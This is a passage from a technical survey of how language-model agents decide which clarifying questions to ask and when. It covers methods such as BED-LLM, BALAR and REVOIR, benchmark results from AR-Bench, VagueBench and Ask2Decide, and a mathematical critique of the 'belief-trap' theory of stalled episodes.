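which defines the value of a belief through the values of the beliefs that can follow it. Solving it exactly is PSPACE-hard when the number of steps is limited, as Chattopadhayay and Halder note, so no efficient general method is known. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

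Approximate planners simplify the calculation. Point-based methods calculate values only for a sample of the beliefs the agent could reach, and POMCP simulates many possible futures and explores the promising ones further. QMDP assumes that the agent will see the true state after its next action. This makes it fast but useless for choosing the router's questions, because it would score every question, including "D?", at 0.9 (certain success minus the penalty for asking).

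### When greedy choice has a guarantee

A greedy agent always asks the question with the best immediate score. It is guaranteed at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the score of the best adaptive plan of the same length if extra questions never reduce the score and the score is *adaptively submodular*. Adaptive submodularity means that a question's expected benefit never rises as answers come in, whatever those answers are.

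Information gain does not have this property. Asking "D?" initially gains 0.211 bits, but after a "no" to "B or C?" it gains 0.333, because D has become more plausible. After a "yes" it gains only 0.049. The average of the two is 0.191, so the gain falls on average but not after every answer.

The fall on average is enough for a weaker guarantee. In *BALAR*, Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox (2026) prove that greedy choice obtains at least 63% of the information that the best fixed list of questions would provide. A fixed list can't adapt to answers, so this doesn't show that greedy choice comes close to the best adaptive plan. The proof also assumes that answers are independent given the state, which is false when errors recur.

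The value of information lacks even the weaker guarantee, because two questions can be worth more than the sum of their separate values. At b(B) = 0.91, in the fourth row above, one more question is worth nothing, but two more are together worth 0.046 before costs.

### From formulas to language models

All these calculations need a list of hypotheses and a probability for each answer. In an open conversation, the language model has to supply both.

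An early method, Uncertainty of Thoughts (2024), looks several turns ahead. The model proposes questions, groups a finite list of possibilities by the answer each implies, and repeats the process for each imagined answer, which builds a tree. The method then passes the expected reductions in uncertainty back up the tree to score the opening question. The tree grows fast. With three candidate questions at each point and two answers to each, looking three turns ahead means evaluating 3 + 18 + 108 = 129 questions.

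According to *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025), this method and several similar ones assume that each hypothesis determines the answer exactly. Under that assumption, the question with the highest information gain is the one whose answer is hardest to predict, usually because it splits the hypotheses most evenly. But an answer can also be hard to predict because the question is vague or irrelevant. For example, someone's favourite ice cream is hard to guess but reveals nothing about their taste in films. Unreliable answers also reduce information gain. If users answered the router's two-part questions correctly only 75% of the time, an agent looking for an even split would still choose "B or C?", even though it would gain only 0.189 bits, far less than "A?".

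#### BED-LLM: sampled hypotheses and token probabilities

At every turn of Twenty Questions, BED-LLM prompts the model for a varied batch of at least 15 hypotheses that fit the answers so far. To check each hypothesis, the model then assigns a probability to every earlier answer under that hypothesis, and the program discards the hypothesis if any of these probabilities is below 0.2. The remaining hypotheses get equal weight, and those that also fit the next answer stay in the list for the next turn.

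The model next proposes 15 questions that should divide the hypotheses evenly. For each hypothesis and question, the program reads the probabilities of the possible answers from the model's token probabilities, which takes up to 225 evaluations per turn. It then calculates each question's information gain and asks the one with the highest. There is no penalty for asking a question. When only one hypothesis is left, the agent guesses it.

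Choudhury and colleagues tested the method on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 miscellaneous things, without giving the agent the lists. These are the success rates with GPT-4o:

| How the agent chooses its question | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes a question | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| The model reasons, then writes a question | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| The model picks from BED-LLM's candidates | 70% | 50% | 42% |
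| Most even split of the filtered hypotheses | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| Information gain with unfiltered hypotheses | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |

BED-LLM raised success by an average of 37.4 percentage points across six models, compared with simply asking the model for a question. The even-split row uses the scoring rule from Uncertainty of Thoughts but not its search over several turns, so the comparison does not show whether that search would help.

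Filtering out hypotheses that contradict earlier answers matters as much as the information-gain formula. Without this filter, GPT-4o did worse on animals and things than when it wrote a question directly. Models do propose contradictory hypotheses. For example, GPT-4o-mini still proposed Rosa Parks and Angela Davis after learning that a civil rights figure was male. If these candidates stay on the list, a question can score well on information gain by ruling out hypotheses the agent should already have dropped.

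The method is slower than prompting the model to write questions directly. With Qwen2.5-72B, the 100 animal games took about two and a half hours, compared with 26 minutes for prompting. The method's advantage was smaller on film preferences, where the hidden state was a paragraph describing a user's taste and the agent could ask five multiple-choice questions.

#### BALAR: probabilities from verbal labels

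BALAR builds its state space from a few features that could affect the answer. For a patient with headaches, the model might propose the feature "trigger pattern", with the values acute, chronic and episodic. Each combination of feature values is one state. The model also writes a set of questions, each with a short list of possible answers.

The model labels each value or answer "likely", "neutral" or "unlikely" instead of giving a probability. A program converts the labels to weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 and scales them to sum to 1, so if "yes" is likely and "no" is unlikely, "yes" gets a probability of 0.8. The program multiplies the probabilities from different features and picks the unused question with the highest information gain. When the user replies in free text, the model labels how well the reply matches each listed answer, and the program applies Bayes' rule.

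When the answer options are known, BALAR stops once one of them reaches a set probability, such as 0.9, or after 25 questions. It also estimates whether the remaining questions could reduce its uncertainty enough in the turns it has left. If not, it adds a new feature and new questions, so it can correct a state space that lacks something important.

This procedure takes an average of 84 to 362 model calls per conversation, depending on the task and model. Many of these calls can run at the same time, and a turn that adds no feature needs only two calls, one of which simulates the user.

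Echarghaoui and colleagues report that BALAR reached 73.6% accuracy on 140 clinical cases with Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 83.6% for the same model when it saw all the patient's information. BALAR's relative improvement over the strongest competing method was 30.5% on these cases, 38.5% on situation puzzles and 14.6% on detective cases. BALAR's results come from the settings that performed best on the test cases themselves. When the researchers chose the settings on separate cases, BALAR still beat the strongest competitor in four of six comparisons.

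Another experiment, limited to ten questions, isolates the effect of question choice. Accuracy on the clinical cases was 67.9% when questions were chosen by information gain, 61.4% when the model chose from the same questions, and 52.1% when they were chosen at random. Without the ability to add features, accuracy was 58.6%, so adding features to the state space mattered more than using information gain instead of the model's own choice.

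#### REVOIR: asking only when the answer improves the result

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use the value of information instead. Their method, REVOIR, has the model propose five interpretations of a request and score each from 0 to 10 on how well it fits the conversation. The scores, scaled to sum to 1, serve as the belief. The model then writes five possible questions and simulates one reply to each question under each interpretation.

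For each of these 25 replies, REVOIR revises its belief, writes a new response to the request and estimates how good that response would be. A single decision can therefore require about a hundred model outputs. REVOIR asks the best question if its expected result, minus penalties, is better than that of responding now. In the question-answering test below, messages carry no penalty up to a word limit that the user sets, and beyond that limit the penalty grows with length.

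The method also covers users who can correct a wrong response. Suppose the router's user can reliably report that a diagnosis was wrong, and each failed attempt reduces the reward by 0.1. Naming the causes in order of probability leads to one failed attempt on average, for a net reward of 0.9. Asking "B or C?" first halves the average number of failed attempts, but the question also reduces the reward by 0.1, leaving 0.85. The agent should therefore start naming causes immediately.

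The main test uses ambiguous factual questions and scores the final answer from 0 to 1. The comparison includes ReAct, a standard prompting method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. These results are for Llama-3.1-8B when the conversation ends with the agent's first answer:

| Method | Questions asked | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 |
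| Best of 20 ReAct samples | 5.63 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, lowest word limit | 1.94 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, highest word limit | 5.57 | 0.553 |
| Same method with information gain, lowest limit | 1.96 | 0.526 |
| Same method with information gain, highest limit | 9.06 | 0.536 |
| Model shown the correct answer | 0 | 0.619 |

REVOIR's main advantage is that it asks fewer questions. It nearly matches ReAct's score with half as many, but when both ask about four questions, their scores are almost equal. The information-gain version keeps asking after more questions stop improving the answer. When users could correct the agent, REVOIR scored 0.57 with a total of 3.6 questions and corrections, while the information-gain version scored 0.58 with 6.9.

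REVOIR did better on simulated cooking tasks, where the agent had to discover preferences such as avoiding dairy milk. It satisfied 49.5% of new users' preferences, and 56.0% when its prompt included other users' preferences as examples. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The examples gave REVOIR a better starting belief, so it needed to ask less.

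### When the probabilities are wrong

All three methods depend on probabilities that a language model supplies directly or indirectly, and different errors in these probabilities have different effects. Suppose the router agent assumes that answers are right 90% of the time when they are right only 60% of the time. It still ranks the questions correctly by information gain, because the error affects them all alike, but it asks when it should stop. It expects "B or C?" to add 0.23 to its chance of success, while the real increase is 0.02, much less than the penalty for asking. If the answers were no better than coin flips, acting on one would reduce its chance of success from 40% to 35%.

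A wrong prior can change the ranking of questions. The model trained on forum posts about D starts with a probability of 0.7 for that cause, so it will calculate that "D?" is the most informative question, with a gain of 0.456 bits. Under the true frequencies, the gain from "D?" is 0.211 bits, less than half the gain from "B or C?".

Strict filtering can also eliminate the true cause. In the router example, a false answer has a probability of 0.1 under the true cause, which is below BED-LLM's threshold of 0.2. A single false answer would therefore remove the true cause, and the check against the full history would remove it again whenever the model proposed it. The chance of this happening within five questions is 41%. The threshold is better suited to Twenty Questions, where most answers are clear, than to a conversation with a forgetful patient.

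Choudhury and colleagues tested a milder mismatch by using one language model to ask questions and a different one to answer them, and BED-LLM kept its advantage. They did not test BED-LLM with people.

Experiments with BALAR show how much the numbers depend on arbitrary choices. Given the same inputs, GPT-5-nano and Qwen2.5-32B chose the same label for only 43.6% of the entries in the tables of answer probabilities. Changing the weights from 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 reduced clinical accuracy from 73.6% to 52.1%, while flatter weights reduced it only to 70.7%. Multiplying the features' probabilities makes overconfidence worse. If five features each give "yes" a probability of 0.8, the combined probability is 0.999, even if all five labels reflect the same piece of medical knowledge.

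Confidence can be corrected afterwards, but this requires cases from the same task with known answers. BALAR's final probabilities were overconfident on the clinical cases for every model tested and underconfident on the detective cases, so a single correction would not suit both.

An agent can also test its assumptions before relying on them. InfoSeeker, introduced in Fang and Ke's *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (2025), does this without explicit probabilities. It first prompts the model to look for gaps in its understanding and plan actions that would test it. The model then summarises the results in response to a second prompt and plans the task itself in response to a third, so a full cycle takes at least three calls. The agent repeats the cycle until it succeeds or runs out of steps, without calculating whether another test is worthwhile.

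In one task, a simulated robot arm always misses its commanded position by the same amount. InfoSeeker with Gemini 2.0 Flash moves the arm to a few places, measures the error and corrects for it. It succeeded 80% of the time, while the best of four other planning methods succeeded 6% of the time. The 74-point improvement in the paper's abstract comes from this result. With GPT-4o, InfoSeeker succeeded 22% of the time on the same task and the best alternative 12%. When GPT-4o had to rearrange several stacks of blocks without knowing whether it was already holding one, InfoSeeker succeeded 26% of the time and the best alternative 50%.

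An agent that asks good questions can still fail if it records the answers badly. Echarghaoui and colleagues examined 93 clinical conversations in which BALAR used all 25 questions, and had a language model list the facts that mattered in each case. BALAR had asked about 98% of these facts, but its most probable state had missing or wrong values for 38% of them.

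## How well models ask without special training

The methods in the previous section use a program to control the questioning. Most agents have no such program, so the model writes its next question or final response itself. A success rate alone is a poor measure of how well it does this.

### What to measure besides success

In the router example, an agent that asks "B or C?" and then names the most probable cause succeeds 63% of the time. An agent that also asks a sensible second question but ignores the answer has the same success rate, so this measure alone doesn't distinguish asking too little from failing to use the answers.

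An agent can also succeed without asking anything, as the router agent would 40% of the time if it always named A. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model solved roughly 60% to 70% of MediQ cases from the opening information alone. This is consistent with the small loss of accuracy that Zou and colleagues found when they replaced the patient's answers with "Unknown". Huang and colleagues' test suite, MT-InfoSeek, repeats each incomplete problem with every hidden answer compatible with it, so guessing the most likely answer no longer helps. The router problem would then have one episode for each cause, and always naming A would score only 25%.

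Their main measure is *final sufficiency*, whether the facts an agent has gathered leave only one possible answer. Suppose an agent knows that a hidden animal is a shark, dolphin, penguin or turtle, learns that it has no gills, and correctly guesses "penguin". The guess counts towards accuracy, but the information was not sufficient, because the dolphin and the turtle were still possible. This definition depends on reliable replies to the agent's questions. For the router, where one reply in ten is false, an evaluator would have to accept a level of belief, such as 0.95, instead of certainty.

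Other measures describe the conversation itself, such as the number of turns, which shows how much of the user's time the agent takes, and the share of questions that reveal something new, which shows how well it uses that time. Repeating a question is wasteful if the answerer never errs, but it can be worthwhile in the router case, where the answerer can err.

An agent should also recover after asking an unhelpful question. Huang and colleagues studied this in logic puzzles with two or three missing facts. They compared conversations in which the first question asked for a needed fact with those in which the first question did not but the second did. For 12 of 14 models, the share of conversations that reached sufficiency differed by at most 5 percentage points, so one wasted turn does little harm. The comparison does not show how often models recover, because it leaves out conversations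 in which the second question also failed to ask for a needed fact.

Finally, the agent has to detect when it has enough information. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always detected that something was missing from the logic puzzles. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it, and they often stopped too early. The agents in SeekerGym also overestimated how much of a document they had found.

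### The 2025 benchmarks

AR-Bench and Multi-Turn Puzzles, two collections of puzzles from 2025, were among the first broad tests of how well models ask questions. Their scores show the weaknesses of models that are now several generations old.

*From Passive to Active Reasoning* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduced AR-Bench, which has three tasks: questioning five suspects to find a murderer, working out the story behind a strange scene, and guessing a four-digit number. The agent gets 25 turns. GPT-4o found the number in 35% of games, although a program that plays well needs at most seven guesses. Undergraduates did far better than GPT-4o.

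The benchmark also lists key questions for each detective case and situation puzzle, and checks how many of them the conversation has answered. By the last turn, GPT-4o had covered 51.2% of them in the detective cases and 44.0% in the situation puzzles. Progress slowed as conversations went on, with average coverage across all models rising by 7.7 points between turns 5 and 10 but by only 2.5 between turns 20 and 25. Giving Llama-3.1-70B 100 turns instead of 25 raised its success at number guessing from 8% to 18% but did little for the other tasks.

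These were the commonest errors, as shares of failed attempts (one attempt can contain several):

| Task | Error | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective cases | Asking about irrelevant times | 10% | 31% |
| Detective cases | Overlooking key evidence | 61% | 15% |
| Situation puzzles | Overlooking key evidence | 36% | 44% |
| Situation puzzles | Inventing details of the story | 90% | 72% |
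| Number guessing | Misreading the feedback | 78% | 61% |
| Number guessing | Not finding the position of a known digit | 81% | 55% |

Models also asked suspects vague questions, such as whether they had noticed anything unusual, and repeated digits that earlier feedback had ruled out.

*Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several Gemini models on five tasks. In three of them, the model must find out a secret word, a user's taste in films, or the logic of hidden circuits. In the fourth, the model and a program take turns choosing words that begin with the last letter of the previous one. In the fifth, Twenty Questions, the model picks the secret and answers the questions, so its high scores there measure consistency, not skill at asking. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 95.5% on that task and 32.2% on the circuits, while the cheapest model in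 the same family scored 82.5% and 4.1%.

Badola and colleagues attribute most errors to poor instruction following, faulty reasoning and poor planning. In one conversation about films, the cheapest model tested whether the user cared about soundtracks by comparing two films that both scored high on soundtrack. The comparison could reveal almost nothing about that preference, but the model concluded that the user disliked soundtracks.

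### Comparison with people

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* compares models with people on its version of Battleship. Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs, with up to 15 yes-or-no questions and 40 shots per game. Three models played on the same boards. A player who hits every ship square and wastes no shots gets a targeting score of 1. Llama-4-Scout scored 0.367, GPT-4o scored 0.450 and GPT-5 scored 0.716. GPT-5 matched or exceeded the average person.

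The stronger players, people and GPT-5, used about eight questions per game and saved some for later. The two weaker models, Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o, used 14 or 15 and tended to ask them all at the start. Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o also asked questions whose answers were already clear from what they had been told (18.5% and 14.6% of their questions, respectively), which people and GPT-5 rarely did. People got their answers from human partners and the models got theirs from GPT-5, so the comparison is not perfectly even, but the two kinds of answerer were about equally accurate.

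Another test, *TurnBench-MS* (2025), used a code-breaking game. People solved every game, while some models solved as few as 17.8% in the harder mode. The Battleship result shows that the best models were already closing such a gap that year.

### Whether models ask at all

Ordinary users don't usually tell an agent to ask questions, as puzzle instructions do. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, examined what models do with incomplete requests when nobody prompts them to ask. Their benchmark, VagueBench, starts from more than 100,000 real requests to a commercial assistant, about 5% of which were complete and detailed enough to use. Language models labelled an average of 1.4 goals and 4.6 details per request.

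Each request then gets two vaguer versions. For example, "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" loses its goal and becomes "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications". The vaguest version is "Help me work on this article". A simulated user knows the full request and reveals a missing item only if the model asks about it. The test set has 250 requests in all three versions. Coverage, in the last column, is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the final answer matches the user's real goals and details.

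| Model or method | Asks when the goal is missing | Asks when goal and details are missing | Asks when nothing is missing | Coverage, vaguest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% | – | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% | – | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% | – | 0.54 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.38 |
| Qwen, prompted to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% | 0.50 |
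| Qwen with Uncertainty of Thoughts | 58.8% | 62.4% | 56.4% | 0.49 |
| Qwen trained on the best conversations | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% | 0.63 |
| Qwen with DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% | 0.67 |

Three more models without special training, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, asked questions in at most 3.6% of cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on direct answers has suppressed the models' existing ability to ask, since a single prompt makes Qwen ask far more often. But the prompted model asks almost as often when no information is missing, so the prompt makes it ask more questions without helping it recognise when one is needed.

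The benchmark treats every direct answer to a vague request as a mistake, which is too strict for the middle version. Most readers would guess that the article needs summarising, and a question would take up the user's time for little benefit. The vaguest version is a better test, and Qwen's coverage on it is 0.38, compared with 0.58 on complete requests.

#### A reward that looks ahead

DialogGRPO is Zhang and colleagues' training method. Before training, a stronger model that can see the missing items writes several candidate questions for each stage of a conversation, and the simulated user answers them. Conversations that have uncovered the same items merge into one state. A question that uncovers something new receives the reward

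R = α × min(new items, cap) + average of (final coverage − λ × number of turns)

The first term is the immediate gain. The average is over sampled continuations of the conversation, so it adds the value of later turns.

Suppose a user wants a laptop. The agent can ask what it is for or what colour it should be, and either question reveals one item, worth 0.1. If later turns are worth 0.8 on average after the question about use and 0.4 after the one about colour, the rewards are 0.9 and 0.5. Both questions would score 0.1 if only the immediate gain counted.

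A question that reveals nothing scores the average lookahead value at that stage minus λ. With λ = 0.05, this is 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55, which is higher than the colour question's score. The rule can therefore rank a useless question above a slightly useful one.

The method turns these rewards into advantages by comparing the candidates at each state, as GRPO does with whole outputs. It then trains the model to imitate the candidates, weighting each one exponentially by its advantage. This stage doesn't need a simulated user.

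Removing the lookahead term lowered coverage on the vaguest requests from 0.67 to 0.60, while removing the immediate gain lowered it only to 0.66. When only the goal was missing, removing the immediate gain had more effect on efficiency, lowering items recovered per turn from 0.76 to 0.68.

Zhang and colleagues also credit the advantages for the trained model's restraint on complete requests, arguing that they discourage asking when every candidate question is poor. The formula does not obviously do this, because equally poor questions all get an advantage of zero and the training still imitates them. Imitating the best conversations without advantages also produced nearly the same restraint (6.4%, against 5.2% with advantages).

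The tendency to ask transferred only partly to ambiguous questions from AmbigQA. The trained Qwen asked 16.3% of the time, up from 1.1%, and a Gemma model trained the same way asked 34.4% of the time. Zhang and colleagues expect smaller gains with real users, who may give partial answers or refuse to elaborate.

### Models from the second half of 2026

The models in the VagueBench table predate GPT-6, and some older results no longer describe the leading models. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling a named customer's flight reservation. The search results showed one reservation but gave the number of matches as two. In 54% of runs across 36 earlier agents, the agent went ahead with the one shown. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra always opened the second record and never acted before working out which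 one the user meant.

However, they need some sign of a problem before they ask. When the search returned one match and gave no hint of another, the same three models acted without asking in 93% to 100% of runs. An agent could do better only by asking every time, because it saw the same thing as when only one reservation existed.

Current models still struggle when they have to work out for themselves which facts are missing. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) test this in *From Questions to Decisions* with Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks such as scheduling drivers. A simulated operator, modelled on 79 sessions with people, knows facts that the records lack, for example that vehicle 1 must return by 10:00. The agent knows its first plan will be scored, so it has a reason to ask before planning. The score is a loss, from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for one that cannot be carried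 out. In a control condition, the agent gets all the facts at the start.

| Model | Questions per task | Loss when it must ask | Loss with all facts | First plans that cannot be carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 81% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 98% |

Many of the hidden facts that affect the best plan have a "twin" that sounds just as important but leaves the best plan unchanged. Before their first plan, the three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the twins. This small preference for relevant facts disappeared on most of the larger tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task there but learned only 37% of the relevant facts.

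Like the simulator for clarifying requests, the operator rejects vague questions, which makes the test harder than many real conversations. The final plan is also a poor measure of how well a model asks. After up to two rejected plans, the three models that asked regularly ended with nearly equal losses of 0.42 to 0.45, although their losses had started far apart.

Models do better when they are told to ask questions and the answers are reliable. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instructs agents to question a simulated client before building software, and uses a second model to check the client's replies. GPT-6 Astra then scored 87.5% on questions about what the client wanted. Its software passed every test in 67 of 100 projects, so understanding the requirements did not guarantee a working product.

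### Poor questions or poor use of answers

A model may fail because it asks poor questions, makes poor use of good answers, or both. Zhou, Feng and colleagues separated these causes in number guessing and situation puzzles by giving several models the same finished transcript, so that any difference in results must come from how the models use it. Huang and colleagues did the same with Twenty Questions. In both studies, stronger models reached the right answer more often, so poor use of answers explains part of the weaker models' failures.

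Badola and colleagues had one model question the user about films and another make the final choice. The score was 75.2% when Gemini 2.5 Pro asked the questions and the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash made the choice, and 75.7% when the roles were reversed. They take this as evidence that the final step is important, but the nearly equal scores suggest that the questions mattered just as much.

In Battleship, better questions alone helped the weaker models only slightly. Choosing questions by information gain raised the targeting scores of Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o by less than 0.03. When a program also chose the shots and decided when to ask, their scores rose to 0.764 and 0.782, above GPT-5's. GPT-5 did not benefit significantly from help with either questions or shots.

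For newer models, the evidence suggests that failures come more from the questions they ask than from how they use the answers. In Ask2Decide, GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly once it had the facts, so most of its loss came from failing to obtain them. Potash (2026), in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, had six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, try to identify one of up to 1,024 encyclopedia paragraphs by questioning a second copy of the same model. The model named a paragraph that its own transcript ruled out in only 2% to 4% of lost games. In 42% to 49%, its questions had failed to separate the target from the paragraph it named.

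Wrong answers from the answerer caused the remaining 47% to 55% of losses. The game allows only the minimum number of questions, ten for 1,024 paragraphs, so the agent cannot use one to check a doubtful answer. The five best models got through each round about 92.8% of the time, which gives them about a 47% chance of getting through all ten. Claude Opus 5 came last, with 28 wins in 68 games, mainly because it gave wrong answers when playing the answerer.

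Despite these results, current models may still use answers poorly. Ask2Decide's control condition states all the facts together, which is easier than collecting them from scattered replies. Huang and colleagues found that models whose questions were equally informative could differ widely in accuracy. Researchers could test both explanations on the same task by exchanging the two halves of an Ask2Decide conversation between a strong and a weak current model, as Badola and colleagues did with films.

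## When a wrong belief stalls the episode

An agent can recover from one misread answer. Suppose the true cause of the router's fault is B. The agent asks "B or C?" and is told yes but records no, so its belief in B falls from 0.3 to 0.06 when it should have risen to 0.54. If the agent then asks "A or D?", correctly hears no and updates exactly, all four probabilities return to their starting values, and the mistake has wasted two questions.

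The agent is worse off if it now favours A so strongly that it explains the second answer away. In *Reducing Belief Deviation* (ICLR 2026), Zou and colleagues call the drift of an agent's belief away from the true state *belief deviation*, and argue that it can reinforce itself. In their example, a situation puzzle about a man who watches his double being executed, the agent asks whether the dead man was an identical twin, is told yes, and then asks the same question in different words.

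The paper that introduces T3 makes two theoretical claims. The first is that a bad belief stops improving past a certain point. The second is that the useless turns that follow cause training to penalize the good questions that came before. T3 ends a training rollout early when progress stalls, and this remedy has better support than the theory.

### The belief-trap region

The theory measures the error in a belief as −log b(s\*), where log is the natural logarithm. The error is 0 when the agent is certain of the truth and grows without limit as b(s\*) approaches 0. For a router with cause A, the error is 0.92 at the start, when b(A) = 0.4, and 4.6 when b(A) = 0.01.

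The *update error* compares two ways of handling the next answer, both starting from the agent's current belief. It is the value of −log b(s\*) after the agent's own update minus the value after an exact Bayesian update, averaged over the agent's possible questions and the answers to them. The central assumption is that this error grows as the belief gets worse:

update error ≥ m × (−log b(s\*)) − c₀, whenever −log b(s\*) ≥ U₀

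Here m is positive, and m, c₀ and U₀ are constants that depend on the agent. The proofs also assume that every answer has a probability of at least η in every state, and that a small change in belief changes the choice of question only slightly. Zou and colleagues then prove that once −log b(s\*) passes a threshold U, the agent's next question doesn't reduce it on average. They define a belief-trap region as a set of beliefs that all have this property and that the agent never leaves once it enters.

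A short argument gives the core of the result. The agent's expected progress is what exact updating would gain minus the update error, and exact updating can gain at most log(1/η) from one question. Therefore

expected progress ≤ log(1/η) − m × (−log b(s\*)) + c₀

In the router, η is 0.1, so exact updating gains at most 2.30. With m = 0.5 and c₀ = 0, progress stops by the time b(A) falls to 0.01. The paper's threshold is much more conservative. It includes a term of at least 2/η, which is 20 here, so the edge of the region is at a belief of less than one in a billion billion.

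The conclusion is thus close to a restatement of the assumption, which is strong. An agent that ignores every answer has an update error of at most 2.30, since that is the most it could have gained. For the error to keep growing, the answers must mislead the agent. With m = 0.5 and b(A) = 0.001, a typical answer would have to reduce b(A) to about a third of its value or less. An agent that ignores every answer also stalls permanently, without any growth in its error, so an episode can stall for a simpler reason than the one in the theorem.

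### Gaps in the proofs

The condition on η fails when answers rule candidates out. In number guessing, circuit identification and preference estimation, a program gives correct answers, so many answers are impossible in some states and η is zero. The threshold is then infinite, and the theorem does not apply to these tasks. A single reliable answer can also correct a very wrong belief. If the router's answers were never wrong, a yes to "Is it A?" would raise b(A) from 0.001 to 1 under exact updating, but only to 0.009 when one answer in ten is false.

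When answers are error-free, an agent that misreads the feedback may strike the true number off its list. Its belief in that number, b(s\*), is then 0, and no later filtering will bring the number back. A language model can still recover, because it rereads the transcript and may notice the mistake.

Zou and colleagues also put an upper limit on the time an agent takes to enter the region, and conclude that an agent without correction will inevitably enter it. This result holds only if even an exact reasoner stays very unsure until the agent is trapped. In the router, the least likely cause starts at 0.1, so −log b(s\*) for an exact reasoner starts at 2.30 or less, and the conditions can hold only if m exceeds 8.7. A single answer would then have to cut the agent's belief in D from 0.1 by a factor of tens of millions. The proof also shows only that the average of −log b(s\*) over many episodes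 passes the threshold, which can happen while many episodes stay below it.

An agent can also escape a region where its expected progress is zero. Suppose the cause is A and the agent has b(A) = 0.01. It keeps asking "Is it A?", doubles b(A) after each yes, and divides it by 512 after each no. Each answer has a 90% chance of being yes, and 512 is 2⁹, so the expected change in log b(A) is zero. But there is a 59% chance that the first five answers are all yes, which would raise b(A) to 0.32. The proof extends its one-step result to all later turns "inductively", but it never shows that the belief stays beyond the threshold after that step.

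### How useless turns could spoil earlier credit

The other theorem concerns the advantages that training calculates from such an episode using generalized advantage estimation, which adds up the changes in estimated value after an action. Zou and colleagues assume that the value rises with b(s\*), with a slope of at least κ, and that b(s\*) falls by at least ρ per turn on average inside the region. They have to assume the fall separately because a lack of expected progress does not imply it. In the doubling example, for instance, the expected b(A) rises from 0.01 to 0.018 after one question.

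Suppose an agent asks a good question, enters the region Δ turns later and spends L more turns there. When γλ is close to 1, the theorem states that the question's expected advantage is negative if

κρ > Δ / L

If this were right, a long enough useless tail would make training discourage any good question that came before it.

No episode can satisfy this condition. Multiplying both sides by L gives κρL > Δ, where κρL is the smallest possible fall in value over the tail. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the value can fall by at most 1, while Δ is at least 1. With Δ = 2 and L = 8, for example, the value would have to fall by more than 0.25 on each of eight turns, or more than 2 in total. A smaller γλ doesn't help, because it reduces the weight of the tail while the first term before the tail keeps its full weight. The bound is too loose to prove anything here, since it allows for every early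 question raising the value by a full point.

A bad ending can still give a good question negative credit, and this is easiest to see with γ = λ = 1, the settings used in the PPO experiments, where the advantage is just the final reward minus the starting value:

Âₜ = R − V(hₜ)

In the earlier example, the estimated chance of success rose from 0.5 to 0.6 and then to 0.8 before a wrong diagnosis, and the first question's advantage was −0.5. Ten useless turns before the diagnosis would not change that advantage unless they changed the chance of success. With λ = 0.5, however, three useless turns during which the value stays at 0.8 would raise the first question's advantage from 0 to about +0.18, because the final failure is further away and counts for less.

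Good questions can also have negative credit on average, even if the value function is accurate. Suppose the router agent names A immediately in half of its rollouts and succeeds 40% of the time. In the other half it first asks "B or C?", but loses track in 70% of those rollouts. It succeeds 10% of the time when it loses track and 90% when it doesn't, for an average of 34%. The starting value is 0.37, so asking has an advantage of −0.03. That figure is correct for this agent, but it makes the agent less likely to ask a question that would improve its success rate if it tracked its belief better. If it lost track only half the time, the advantage would be +0.05. Zou and colleagues later studied this dependence under the name information self-locking.

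### Measured errors and advantages

To test the growth assumption, Zou and colleagues collected more than 150,000 updates from Qwen2.5 models on preference estimation. Nobody can read b(s\*) from these models, so they used the squared distance between the agent's estimated weights and the true ones instead. They also replaced exact Bayesian updating with a simpler formula that treats the user's yes or no as a measurement of +1 or −1. For each range of distances above a cutoff, they took the 10th percentile of the update error, then fitted a line to these values. The slope was 0.097 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.466 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

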